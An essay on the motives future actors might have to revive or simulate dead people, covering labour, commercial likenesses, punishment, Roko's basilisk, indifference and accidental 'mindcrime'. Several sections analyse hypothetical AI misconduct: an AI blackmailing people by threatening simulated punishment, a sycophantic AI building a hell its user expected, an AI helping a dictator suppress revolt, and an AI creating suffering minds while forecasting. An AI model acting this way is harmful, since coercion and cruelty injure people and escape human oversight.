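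Fiction has explored this fear. In qntm's short story "Lena", people are still copying an early brain scan and putting the copies to work decades after it was made. In Larry Niven's novel *A World Out of Time*, a man frozen in the 20th century wakes in another man's body, and the state will discard him unless he qualifies as a starship pilot. Both scenarios depend on employers having nothing better than an old human mind to do the work.

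### Cheaper and more willing minds

Employers could probably use minds built for the job instead of reviving past people. A revived person has to learn what has changed since she died. She gets tired, misses her family and may refuse to work. A purpose-built mind would not need childhood memories or persuasion. Such minds would also suit someone who wants experimental subjects, unless the experiment is about a particular person.

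Copying would not give the dead an advantage over AI either. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that a single successful AI agent can work in many jobs at once, and might come to dominate a labour market in a way no human worker could. A company that uses ordinary AI can make the same saving by training one agent and copying it.

An emulation would also have to reproduce a lot of biology that is irrelevant to the job. *Replication Ethics* suggests that analysis and optimisation might reduce the computing and energy an emulation needs. But an employer who wanted only a person's legal skill would have a reason to remove everything else, and could end up with a useful program that was no longer much like that person.

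The argument fails if people learn to copy brains before they can build capable artificial workers. Hanson had some reason to expect this. He asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about a century. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as among the most uncertain in Hanson's book.

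Since then, most of the progress has been in AI rather than brain emulation. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI systems can now partly or entirely do data analysis, translation, software development, document review and forecasting. Hanson's examples of the first people worth copying were software engineers and lawyers, whose work includes several of these tasks. Researchers simulating a fly still have to guess how each neuron behaves. By the time anyone can run a copy of a preserved programmer, customers will probably have been using AI programmers for decades.

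A sudden breakthrough in brain scanning probably wouldn't change this. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, so the technology that makes brains cheap to copy would also compete with the copies for jobs. Lasting demand for human minds would need something stranger, such as a treaty that banned advanced AI but left emulation legal, or a valuable skill that AI never learned. Employers might also trust a human mind more than an AI for some sensitive jobs. Even then, they could use scans of living experts, who would know more about the current world than people from the past.

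One job that no artificial worker can do is to be a test patient for revival. A company can practise on animals, but eventually it has to try reviving a human. The first patient might come back badly damaged, and the company might learn a lot from the failure. But it would need only a few such patients, and it could hardly attract paying customers without trying to make them well.

### Selling access to people

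A business can also make money from simulated people without putting them to work. Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, considers three ways to do it. In the first, an organisation runs a simulation as an internal project to solve a problem of its own, perhaps to teach history or produce data to train AI. In the second, a provider sells clients access for a single fee or a subscription. In the third, the provider runs a platform where other companies add content, and users, companies or both pay to take part. He thinks a project could turn into a service and then a platform as its owner found more ways to make money.

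These models would affect the inhabitants differently. The operator of an internal project has a reason to stop it once the problem is solved. A subscription could keep the same people running for centuries, but would also give the provider a reason to change them whenever clients got bored. On a platform, thousands of outside companies might have power over the inhabitants. A family would want its revived grandmother to be comfortable, but clients who had paid for an exciting war might not mind if the soldiers suffered.

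Katsamakas argues that any simulation must have a business justification, because even an advanced civilisation would want to use its resources productively. He suggests that a simulation lasting 15 billion years would be a poor use of time, which might be evidence that we are not in one. This assumes that a simulator would have to run the whole history, and slowly enough to make the wait tedious. The claim that there must be a business case also seems too strong, since people spend money on hobbies and on dying relatives without expecting any return.

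A famous person is the most plausible exception to the cheaper-substitute argument, because customers may want that person and nobody else. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that demand for human performers in sport and the arts will last longer than most demand for labour, because audiences care that the performer is human. Copying would make a star far more profitable. Hanson points out that an em celebrity could make a new copy for every fan who wanted to meet her. A million fans could each spend an hour with their own copy of her, which would exist only for that hour.

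She might prefer this to staying dead, or she might hate it. Her employer would want her as fans remember her, so it might keep starting from the same scan and never let a copy grow older or change her style. If a program without her mind could sing and joke just as she did, a company would have to revive her only if customers insisted on the original and could check that they were getting it.

### What sellers offer now

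Companies already sell AI likenesses of the dead, such as chatbots, cloned voices and generated video. These likenesses are evidence only of what users and sellers want, not of whether anyone can bring a person back, because they are not revived minds.

Divon and Pentzold (2025), in *Artificially alive*, analysed 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia, though their allAfrica essay, *AI Can Make the Dead Talk*, gives the number as more than 70. They found three main uses. Entertainers recreate dead stars, families talk to imitations of lost relatives, and campaigners make victims of violence appear to testify about what happened to them. Divon and Pentzold call this "spectral labor" because other people extract and sell dead people's data, likeness and emotional appeal without their consent. The phrase is a metaphor, since the dead do no work, but it describes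 the commercial relationship well because living people receive the money.

Divon told 404 Media, in *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*, that most of the cases were one-off projects by families, museums, advocacy groups or startups. He worried about a patent Meta filed in 2023 for simulating a user's social media activity after death, because it would build the practice into a huge platform. Meta said it had no plans to pursue the idea.

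The actor Val Kilmer, who died in April 2025, is a recent example. According to the Associated Press' *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026), he had signed on to play a priest in *As Deep as the Grave* but became too ill to film. The producers paid his estate and, with its permission, used AI to create his performance. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reported in December that the company expects to release the film in 2027. Kilmer's case is better than most because he had agreed to the role. Under the actors' union's rules, an authorised representative or the union can consent if the performer didn't do so before death. That is reasonable for a generated image, but if studios could one day run a copy of an actor's mind, the same rule would let his heirs hire him out without his consent, even though he could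 be asked.

Companies also make likenesses of ordinary people. According to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026), startups build them from emails, photos and voice recordings so that family and friends can interact with them after the person dies. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) audited the public pages of 93 services, 53 of which concerned dead humans. For 51 of those 53, the pages gave too little information for an outsider to tell who had authority to create the likeness or how anyone checked that authority. For 45, they gave similarly little information about deleting or exporting the data.

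Some of these companies may have good safeguards that they don't advertise, and the audit relied mainly on English-language pages and a single coder. It also counted services, not customers or revenue, so it doesn't measure the size of the market. Still, the typical service makes it much easier to create a dead person's likeness than to object to one. If companies ran revived minds in the same way, the account holder would have most of the power, and the revived person would need somebody else to complain for her.

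A small experiment suggests that customers want chatbots that speak as the dead. HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026) reports that Jed Brubaker and Jack Manning, of the University of Colorado Boulder, built chatbots for 16 bereaved volunteers from details that each volunteer supplied. One version spoke about the dead person in the third person, and the other spoke as the dead person. The volunteers strongly preferred the second, and all said they would try the experience again.

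Each volunteer talked to the chatbots for only 20 minutes, and people who volunteer for such a study are probably keener than most. Still, the result fits the idea that a fairly crude imitation, made without a preserved brain, can satisfy a grieving customer. However, one man nearly ended his session when the imitation of his stepfather called him "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used. Customers like him would give companies a reason to seek better data, and a preserved brain might be the best data available. A company could use the brain to correct the chatbot's vocabulary without ever reviving the person.

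## Punishment, coercion and cruelty

An employer won't revive a preserved accountant if software does her job for less. But cheaper software doesn't protect her from someone who hates her and wants her in particular to suffer, because that person won't accept a substitute.

Future people might harm the dead for four reasons, and only some of these require the actual person.

| Aim | Does it need the actual person? | Would a program that feels nothing do? |
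|---|---|---|
| Punish someone for what they did or believed | Yes | No |
| Make an example of someone to influence others | Only their name and likeness | Yes, if the audience can't tell |
| Put pressure on those who care about the victim | Only if they care about that person in particular | Yes, if they can't tell |
| Enjoy someone's suffering | No | Not if the tormentor wants real suffering |

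*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* uses "sadism" for any direct preference that there be more suffering. The term therefore covers both a torturer who enjoys his work and a judge who takes no pleasure in it but thinks the victims deserve it. That is sensible when estimating how much suffering there might be, but the difference matters to someone in storage, because a torturer could choose them even if they had done nothing a judge would want to punish.

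### Would anyone go to the trouble?

In an online debate about cryonics, one participant asked what would happen if a theocracy revived unbelievers and tortured them as a theme-park exhibit. Most respondents thought nobody would bother. They argued that a frozen person has little to offer, so anyone who pays to revive them probably wants to help them, and a society that doesn't care will leave them frozen. Another participant pointed out that storage tanks need regular refills of liquid nitrogen, so a society that collapsed into constant war would lose its frozen patients long before it learned to revive them. Someone also suggested that frozen unbelievers would be safer than living ones, since they would have no record of opposing the regime and could convert on waking.

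These replies are convincing if the future society is indifferent to past people, but much less so if it is vindictive. Rulers have gone to some trouble to punish people who could no longer feel it. In 897 Pope Stephen VI put the corpse of Pope Formosus on trial. In 1661 England's restored monarchy dug up Oliver Cromwell's body and hanged it for his part in killing Charles I.

Both men were famous and had living enemies. An accountant who wakes after 150 years will have no personal enemies left. She has more to fear from a regime that condemns whole categories of people, such as unbelievers, class enemies or perhaps everyone who ate meat. To condemn her, such a regime would need only a record of what she did or believed, and her own brain might supply it. Converting after she wakes would not help her much if her captors could read her memories.

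The people who revive her also may not be the people who harm her. A well-meaning company might revive her because her contract requires it, and a cruel government might take over later. The participant who had raised the theocracy conceded that it was less likely than other societies to develop the technology. They thought it more realistic that a selfish elite would keep a few hundred revived people as research subjects or museum exhibits and prevent them from killing themselves. That elite would be using people rather than punishing them, but someone being punished might also be unable to kill herself, because anyone who can repair a dead brain can probably keep a person alive against her will.

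### How many people want a hell?

Some survey evidence suggests that the wish for extreme punishment is fairly common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which David Althaus posted in February 2026, describes a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. To be counted as holding this wish, respondents had to agree that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also had to choose "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

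The essay warns that people answer abstract questions unreliably, that many participants contradicted themselves, and that some may have rushed through the survey for the money. Its criteria also excluded nearly two-thirds of the people surveyed. The share who would help build a hell is probably much lower than the share who endorsed one in a survey, because endorsing one is far easier. But even a small share could be enough if one of those people controlled a lot of computers. If a punisher applied the 1% figure to everyone who has ever lived, about a billion people would qualify for punishment.

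Most religious believers would reject the idea of humans building a hell. Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God, and according to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed such a project. The essay suggests that a fanatic might still want to make scripture literally true, or that a sycophantic AI might build a heaven and a hell unasked because its user expected them to exist. Since the hell of scripture contains the dead, a literal version would need past people. But if the AI only had to convince its user, programs that screamed realistically would be enough. Secular fanatics might treat "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" in a similar way.

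A punisher who wants to punish only the guilty must also consider whether the revived person is the one who committed the crimes. Hitler's followers burned his body, so anyone who wanted to punish him would have to reconstruct him from records. If the copy is someone else, the punisher would be torturing an innocent man who remembers crimes he didn't commit. A careful judge would worry about this, though a fanatic might not. A well-preserved brain reduces the doubt because it allows a more accurate revival, so preserving a brain well enough to make revival worthwhile also makes its owner a better target for punishment.

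### Making an example of the dead

A ruler might punish a dead rebel to frighten living ones. A convincing video would usually be enough, and companies already make AI likenesses of the dead. The ruler would need the rebel's actual mind only if the audience could check whether it was being punished.

A government could also publicly threaten to punish the preserved brains of its enemies. After they died, it would still have a reason to carry out the threat, because other people would be watching to see whether it kept its word. Without such an audience, punishing the dead deters nobody. The best-known argument about punishment by a future AI tries to show that the threat of punishment could work even without one.

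### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people for what they did before it existed. Others named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger. *Roko's basilisk*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives its history. Roko imagined a highly moral AI that would want to exist as soon as possible. It might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good future, and the AI itself, more likely. If someone it had committed to punishing died before it existed, the AI would have to revive or simulate them to carry out the threat.

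*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build an AI of this kind, not as a way to raise money.

The main objection, which commenters made at the time, is that the AI would have no reason to follow through once it exists. Torturing a simulation of someone in 2100 can't change how little he donated in 2010, and it takes computing power that the AI could use for something else. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore not torture him.

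Some other decision theories leave room for the threat. Suppose that Alice lives before Bob, an AI, but has read his source code. The code makes Bob reward her if she left him money and harm her if she didn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, the threat can influence her before he does. Bob might then reason that his choice and her prediction of it must match, much as two copies of a program must give the same output. On timeless decision theory, which LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, a match of this kind can be a reason to act even though Bob can't change the past. In simplified form, Bob has a reason to carry out the threat when

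$$\lambda\,G > C$$

Here $G$ is what he gains if Alice pays, $C$ is what he loses by punishing her, and $\lambda$ measures how much her payment depends on whether he is the kind of AI that punishes. A causal decision theorist sets $\lambda$ to zero.

For real people, $\lambda$ should be about zero under the other theories too, since nobody can read the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He added that the AI would prefer people to believe the threat without it having to spend resources on carrying it out. Its victims would have to understand the AI extremely well to rule out a bluff.

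Even a perfectly informed Alice could refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent called Fiona who considers what would follow if her way of reasoning led to refusal. A blackmailer who can predict that she won't give in never makes the threat. How well a victim can resist blackmail depends heavily on its decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a researcher who has access to an AI's original source code and might use it for blackmail. An AI that follows causal decision theory could rewrite itself to refuse future threats, but it would still be exposed to blackmail based on the code it had before the rewrite.

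Roko's threat would work only if the AI had an unusual decision theory and the victim could both predict the AI in detail and be influenced by that prediction, which no living person can do.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later called his reaction foolish, and said he had reacted out of anger that Roko would publish an idea Roko himself thought was dangerous, not because he believed Roko was right. The ban made the idea famous. Other websites took the ban as evidence that LessWrong users accepted the argument, although most had rejected it.

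### People as leverage

A threat against simulated people is more likely to work on a living person who cares about them. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns that one side in an escalating conflict might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to force the other to yield.

Someone who wants to coerce a widow has to threaten to harm her husband, or something she can't distinguish from him. If they want to coerce a government or an AI that cares about all suffering, they can threaten any conscious minds, and threatening more of them adds pressure. A forgotten stranger from 1850 is therefore useless for coercing the widow, and no more useful than a newly made mind for coercing the government. A revived grandmother is in more danger, because the family that loved her enough to bring her back would also give a lot to protect her.

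Someone who makes such a threat would usually prefer not to carry it out. The victims suffer if the target refuses or demands proof. A known policy of refusing may discourage threats, as it does for Fiona, but it fails against a blackmailer who doesn't predict the refusal, and the simulated people then suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics make this kind of failure more likely. Their enemies readily believe their threats but not their promises, which makes a peaceful agreement hard to reach.

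### Cruel rulers who never die

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) looks at people with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (the habit of manipulating others for one's own ends). It cites Albert Speer's recollection that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. Hitler was punishing those men as well as enjoying their deaths, so other victims would not have satisfied him. A sadist without a grudge has no reason to repair a stranger's frozen brain, though he might use a brain scan that was already in circulation.

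Such people are rare, but Althaus and Baumann think they may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because they are often obsessed with power and willing to deceive people to get it. In the past, their rule has always ended. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But an AI that obeyed a dictator could suppress every revolt, and a dictator who became an emulation might never die. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann want the first candidates for emulation screened for these traits, since early emulations could greatly influence the society that follows.

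They say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase risks such as war and extremism. They also acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. The possibility of permanent rule depends less on this evidence, because it requires only one such person in power at the wrong time.

Cruel people could cause great suffering without controlling everything. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects fanatics to lose in the long run, because dogma leads to bad science and intolerance drives away allies. It counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. But it also describes a future in which fanatics permanently keep a small share of space, because defence is easier than attack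 and other powers don't want to intervene. North Korea has survived for decades for roughly these reasons. Even 1% of the reachable universe could contain an astronomical number of suffering minds.

That would be an s-risk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines as a risk of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The guide distinguishes between deliberate harm, suffering that is a side effect of other goals, and suffering that no agent causes. Deliberate harm may be the least common of the three, but it could cause the most intense suffering, because someone would be trying to make it worse.

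### Small chances of very long suffering

The threat to the future as a whole is larger than the threat to any one person in storage, because most victims of a future tyrant would probably be living people or new minds. For the person in storage, punishment by category seems the most likely of these dangers. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a vindictive regime controls her brain when revival becomes possible, a 10% chance that such a regime cares about punishing the dead, and a 20% chance that it considers her guilty. Her risk is then one in a thousand, but each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

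A one-in-a-thousand risk would be tolerable if the harm were limited, but a simulated victim might not be able to die. If the regime would torture her for a million years, that risk equals 1,000 expected years of torture, while an even chance of 1,000 happy years equals only 500 expected happy years. One participant in the cryonics debate would have turned down a wonderful future if it carried a one-in-a-million chance of endless torment.

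This reasoning can be taken too far, because anyone can describe a longer torment with a smaller probability. If only length mattered, the least believable threats would always get the most weight. Threats with a known mechanism, such as a long-lived tyranny, deserve much more weight than Roko's AI. Kind revivers could also keep someone happy for a million years. If both futures lasted equally long, with a 50% chance of the good one and a 0.1% chance of the bad one, the gamble would break even for someone who thinks 500 good days are just enough to make up for one day of torture. Some people would accept that trade, but others would refuse it for any number of good days.

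## Indifference and the choice not to do it

Most of the actors who could one day revive or simulate past people may never do either, because they think it wrong or don't care. A person in storage would then stay dead. She would miss whatever a kind reviver might have given her, but she would also escape anyone who would have revived her to punish her.

### A ban or a loss of interest

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* suggests two reasons why nearly all advanced civilisations might choose not to run ancestor simulations. They might all conclude that such simulations are wrong because the people inside suffer. Bostrom doubts this, since we usually think it is very good that the human race exists. Each civilisation would also need some way to stop dissenters from running simulations anyway. Alternatively, almost everyone might lose the desire to run them. Civilisations far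 more intelligent than ours might have nothing to learn from rerunning history, and might consider simulations for fun an inefficient way to get pleasure compared with stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

Both routes allow very few exceptions. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could simulate at least a million human histories a second, or about 30 trillion a year. If one civilisation in ten survives, and each survivor interested in simulating history runs one of these computers for a year, simulated histories will outnumber original ones if more than about one survivor in three trillion is interested.

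The same problem arises inside a single civilisation. Someone who controlled a millionth of that computer could rerun human history every second. If a civilisation had a trillion members, and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping both the desire and the means to do so, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The Sentience Institute report concludes that civilisations that abstain probably have central control or nearly universal compliance, since simulations would eventually take few resources.

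A civilisation that banned simulated histories to prevent the suffering in them could still let doctors revive someone with a preserved brain, because reviving her would not require anyone to relive a war. If a civilisation had instead lost human desires in general, probably nobody would want her back.

Harris offers a third route, which builds on Greene's warning about shutdown and doesn't depend on any agreement. An unsimulated computer can support only so many nested simulations, and one too many could shut down every level that depends on that computer. A civilisation that doesn't know its own level takes a risk when it starts even a small simulation, because the people inside may start others. A civilisation that might be simulated therefore has a selfish reason not to run simulations, whatever others do. Harris contrasts this with climate change, where a country can gain by polluting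 even though all countries would be better off if they all stopped.

This is a reason to avoid simulating long histories whose inhabitants might build advanced computers. It hardly applies to a simulated party that lasts one night, or to a revived grandmother in a virtual village. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, suggests that simulators could also reduce the danger by limiting how much computing power a simulated civilisation uses, or by ending the civilisation without necessarily ending the individuals in it.

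In the Sentience Institute report, Bradford Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious inhabitants become feasible, there is about a 25% chance that nobody runs thousands of them. He puts the chance of a universally enforced human ban at only about 5%, and the chance that humans lose control to AIs that choose not to run such simulations at about 15%. These are one philosopher's guesses, and they cover simulations of any conscious beings, including invented ones.

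### Why the future might not care about us

Robin Hanson accepts Bostrom's three options and thinks the future mostly won't choose to simulate us. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. He develops the argument in a blog post, *Sim Argument Confidence*.

Hanson first argues that interest in the past fades quickly. The world's population roughly halves with each millennium you go back through the farming era, but he thinks interest in stories and games about those periods falls much faster, so the year 500 gets far less than half the attention of the year 1500. He grants that people are especially interested in ancient Greece, Rome, China and Egypt, which resembled and influenced us most, but says we consume few stories even about them.

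If interest fell to a fifth with each millennium while population halved, interest per person would fall to two-fifths. After ten millennia, each person would get about a ten-thousandth of the attention that each person in the simulators' own recent past gets. But the number of simulations we appear in also depends on how many there are altogether, and a ten-thousandth of 30 trillion histories is three billion.

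The rest of Hanson's argument is more relevant to that total. Descendants who had adapted to a very different world would probably spend less of their income on simulated stories and games, and would mostly want characters like themselves. They might also be poor. Hanson expects copied minds to earn barely enough to cover the cost of running themselves. If that were true of these descendants, and a conscious character took nearly as much computing as one of them, they couldn't afford many conscious characters. Someone with 2% of her income to spare would have to save for almost 14 years to pay for 100 conscious guests at a one-day party.

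I think this is the strongest part of the argument against entertainment as a motive, but it depends on a competitive economy in which almost nobody is rich. A government, a wealthy owner of hardware or a singleton could still pay for a great many characters. The argument also gives poor simulators a reason to use characters that feel nothing, so Hanson's older guess that most historical simulations will be for stories and play would still stand.

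A reader of the post objected that search data show no steady decline in interest. According to the reader, Google Trends shows about as much interest in ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece as in the Renaissance, the American Civil War or the First World War. The Middle Ages attract three times as much interest, the Second World War ten times as much, and the Napoleonic Wars only a sixth as much. The reader agreed that people who lived before writing attract little interest.

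These figures count against a smooth decline in interest, but they compare periods of very different lengths. Ancient Egypt lasted about 3,000 years and the Second World War lasted six, so on these figures the war gets about 5,000 times as much interest per year of history. On this per-year measure, which the reader also suggested, Hanson looks closer to right about ordinary periods. But interest still clusters around dramatic events, and the arrival of advanced AI might be one. Hanson makes an exception for especially interesting people. Bostrom similarly thinks simulators might prefer world-historical figures, which would do little for ordinary people who lived through the same events.

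### What Hanson's polls show

In August 2020 Hanson asked people on Twitter to choose among Bostrom's options. About 40% said that Bostrom was wrong or that other options existed, and the rest split roughly evenly among the three. Hanson also asked for the chance of each option and fitted a lognormal curve to the answers, which gave these medians:

| Option | Median of the fitted curve |
|---|---|
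| We are living in a simulation | 0.11% |
| The future will not be able to make many simulated people | 347% |
| The future will choose not to simulate people from our era | 16% |
| Bostrom's argument is wrong | 27% |

A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so its median can exceed 100% when many answers are high, even though a probability cannot. The 347% figure suggests that respondents thought the future would probably lack the ability, but it doesn't measure how probable they thought this was. Respondents were most confident that they are not in a simulation.

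Hanson's own view got little support in the polls, where his option had a median of only 16%. The polls also don't directly measure what future people will want. Respondents may have rejected the simulation option because it sounds absurd, and then assigned their remaining confidence to the other options by default. Bostrom has noticed that people who accept his argument often find one of the three options obvious, but disagree about which.

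Hanson's doubts about simulation don't extend to cryonics. In *Cryonics Chances*, which Clark (2024) forwarded to a mailing list in *Fwd*, Hanson reports polls that split the success of cryonics into eight steps. The median respondent saw about an 81% chance that a civilisation able to revive them would choose not to. Hanson thinks this estimate is quite wrong and should be easy to correct, though he doesn't explain why in the post. Respondents worried much less about their quality of life after revival than about whether anyone would choose to revive them.

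One can consistently expect revival and doubt simulation. Hanson puts the number of people signed up for cryonics at about 4,000, so a large civilisation could revive them all even if hardly anyone in it cared, and a single enthusiast might be enough. But an enthusiast would need each person's preserved brain to revive them, and whoever owns the storage tank can refuse access, whereas simulating the past requires only a computer.

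Revival also depends on people caring enough to keep brains preserved until it becomes possible. A few decades of neglect could destroy a brain that people a century later would have been glad to revive. Respondents gave a median chance of only 2.7% that storage organisations would keep them frozen until a capable civilisation arose and then allow their revival.

### Preserved brains as material

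An AI that placed no value on humans would have little reason to revive anyone. If its only goal were to build as many solar panels as possible, it could use a cryonics facility's steel, electronics and land, and the carbon and water in the bodies, without repairing any brains. Purpose-built minds would also make better workers than revived humans. So the AI would probably dismantle the facility, or leave it alone until the liquid nitrogen boiled away and the bodies thawed.

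This would end any chance of revival for the people inside, but a brain in liquid nitrogen has no activity and so, as far as anyone knows, no experience. Taking it apart would cause no pain, and nobody would wake up in the AI's power. Someone who fears a terrible revival can therefore count this among the safe outcomes, about the same for her as burial, even though it would be a catastrophe for everyone alive at the time.

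An AI whose designers tried to make it care about people, and only partly succeeded, could treat them worse than an indifferent AI would. If it valued the number of living humans but not whether they were happy, it might revive everyone in storage and refuse to let them die.

Even an AI with no interest in human welfare might find human history useful. *Our Reality* considers a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To predict what other superintelligences it might meet, it could run many simulations of the years in which species like ours build their first superintelligence.

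That AI would be indifferent to the people in its simulations, yet it might create billions of them. It wouldn't need anyone's preserved brain to do so.

### Minds that nobody meant to create

The paperclip maximizer simulates people deliberately, but an AI could also create minds as a by-product of some other computation, without anyone attending to their welfare. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime", and Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes several ways it could happen. An AI's best model for predicting a human might be detailed enough to be a person. An AI that considered whether aliens were simulating it might model those aliens in so much detail that the models became conscious. The most efficient design for some component of an AI might also be a mind.

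For example, suppose an AI wants to know which offer a mayor will accept for a piece of land. It builds 1,000 models of him that fit the evidence, makes each one an offer, and deletes them once they answer. If it made a million predictions like this every day, and each model ran for one subjective minute, it would create a billion minds a day with about 1,900 years of experience between them.

A capable AI might not simulate specific people one after another. It could reason about probabilities instead, much as an insurer predicts deaths without modelling anyone's last illness. But even an incomplete model of a person might be conscious, and nobody knows how much detail that would take.

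Conscious by-products also might not suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that a conscious system can suffer only if it has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and cannot recognise its self-model as only a model (which Metzinger calls transparency). If designers could reliably prevent any one of these, the system would not suffer. This looks more feasible for an AI's internal components, which might work perfectly well without a self-model, than for models of humans. Humans meet all of these conditions, and a model that left out fear and pain would predict people badly.

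People could easily overlook these minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which treats digital minds as still largely hypothetical, notes that it is easier to tell which systems seem to matter morally than which ones do. A chatbot with a human face attracts sympathy more readily than a forecasting routine. Saad gives about a 40% chance that, if conscious simulations become feasible, people will run thousands of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious. He also warns that a superintelligence could wrongly classify its own subprocesses as unconscious, or mistake their bad experiences for good ones. It might also have learned its values from a decent human who didn't care about subprocesses.

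*The Interests of Digital Minds* compares people who act despite such doubts to two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what may be somebody knocking inside, and the other says they should start the fumigation because they can't be sure. Careless users may not even look for signs that someone is there.

Careless simulation could be worse than neglect, because neglect creates no minds. It could also be worse than deliberate interest, even when the interest is selfish. An audience gets bored and a company has to satisfy its customers, so both have some reason to look at what is happening inside the simulation. A careless AI looks only at the answer, so nobody would think to make a small change to the program, even if it would remove all the suffering without affecting the result.

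The number of simulated minds would depend on how many predictions were worth making, and almost any goal gives an AI reasons to predict things. Kind civilisations could therefore create such minds by accident, and a ban on ancestor simulations wouldn't stop them if they didn't realise that their forecasting software contained people. A sadist would probably treat each victim worse, but sadists with that much power may be rare, while nearly every advanced civilisation would make forecasts.

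Most by-product minds might have fairly ordinary experiences before they ended. The simulated mayor, for example, spends his minute thinking about land prices. But an AI planning for wars, famines or interrogations would model how people behave in those conditions, and the minds it simulated would have to go through something like them.

Few of these minds would be copies of the preserved dead, since an AI usually has more reason to predict people who are still making decisions. But a preserved person's brain might be one of the few complete records of a human mind. An AI could scan it to improve its general model of people, running the copy thousands of times in the process. This would be more dangerous for her than an AI that scrapped her storage tank for materials.

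## From motives to the distribution of outcomes

Most simulated people could live under someone who cared nothing for them, even if most actors who could revive or simulate the dead declined to and most of the others were kind. A family that wants its grandmother back creates one mind, while a careless AI that models people to predict them might create a billion a day. The number of actors who share a motive is only one of the things that determine how many minds they create.

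### Counting minds and counting years

Suppose that $A_i$ actors have motive $i$, that each of them runs $R_i$ simulations, and that each run contains $M_i$ minds. The motive's share of all minds is

$$\text{share of minds}_i = \frac{A_i\,R_i\,M_i}{\sum_j A_j\,R_j\,M_j}$$

where the sum in the denominator covers every motive. To get its share of life-years, multiply each term by the average length of life, $L$:

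$$\text{share of life-years}_i = \frac{A_i\,R_i\,M_i\,L_i}{\sum_j A_j\,R_j\,M_j\,L_j}$$

Averages can mislead here if the actors who run the most simulations also run the largest ones. Suppose one actor runs a single simulation of one mind, and another runs 1,000 simulations of 1,000 minds each. Together they create just over a million minds, but multiplying the number of actors by their average number of simulations and average simulation size gives only about half that. It is safer to add up the minds each actor creates.

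In an invented example, 100 actors have the necessary technology and 80 of them abstain. Fifteen each restore all 100 billion people who have ever lived, once, and give each person 10,000 years of life. The other five are researchers who each run 1,000 historical experiments. Every experiment contains a billion people, who live for 50 years.

| | Actors | Minds | Life-years | Years of ordinary historical life |
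|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the dead | 15 | 1.5 trillion | 15,000 trillion | 75 trillion |
| Run experiments | 5 | 5 trillion | 250 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Restored people's share | | 23% | 98% | 23% |

Restorers outnumber researchers three to one, but each researcher creates ten times as many people as a restorer does, so restored people are only 23% of minds. They have 98% of the life-years because they live 200 times as long as the people researchers create.

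The last column counts only the years that look like an ordinary life in some past period. The assumption is that the restorers rerun history, so each restored person's first 50 years count. Since everyone contributes 50 years, differences in length of life no longer affect the share, which returns to 23%.

Which column to use depends on the question. The count of minds shows what sort of life a typical simulated person gets. Judging whether the simulations do more good than harm requires counting life-years and weighting them by how good or bad they are. In the example, the total is positive unless a year in an experiment is more than 60 times as bad as a year of restored life is good. The last column gives a starting estimate for someone who seems to be living an ordinary 21st-century life and wonders who might be simulating her. Nobody 3,000 years into an afterlife is in her position,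 so those years shouldn't affect her estimate. She would still need to consider what her own life has been like.

A woman in cryonic storage can't tell from any of the columns what will happen to her. If the researchers invented all of their subjects, the example contains 15 copies of her, all made by restorers.

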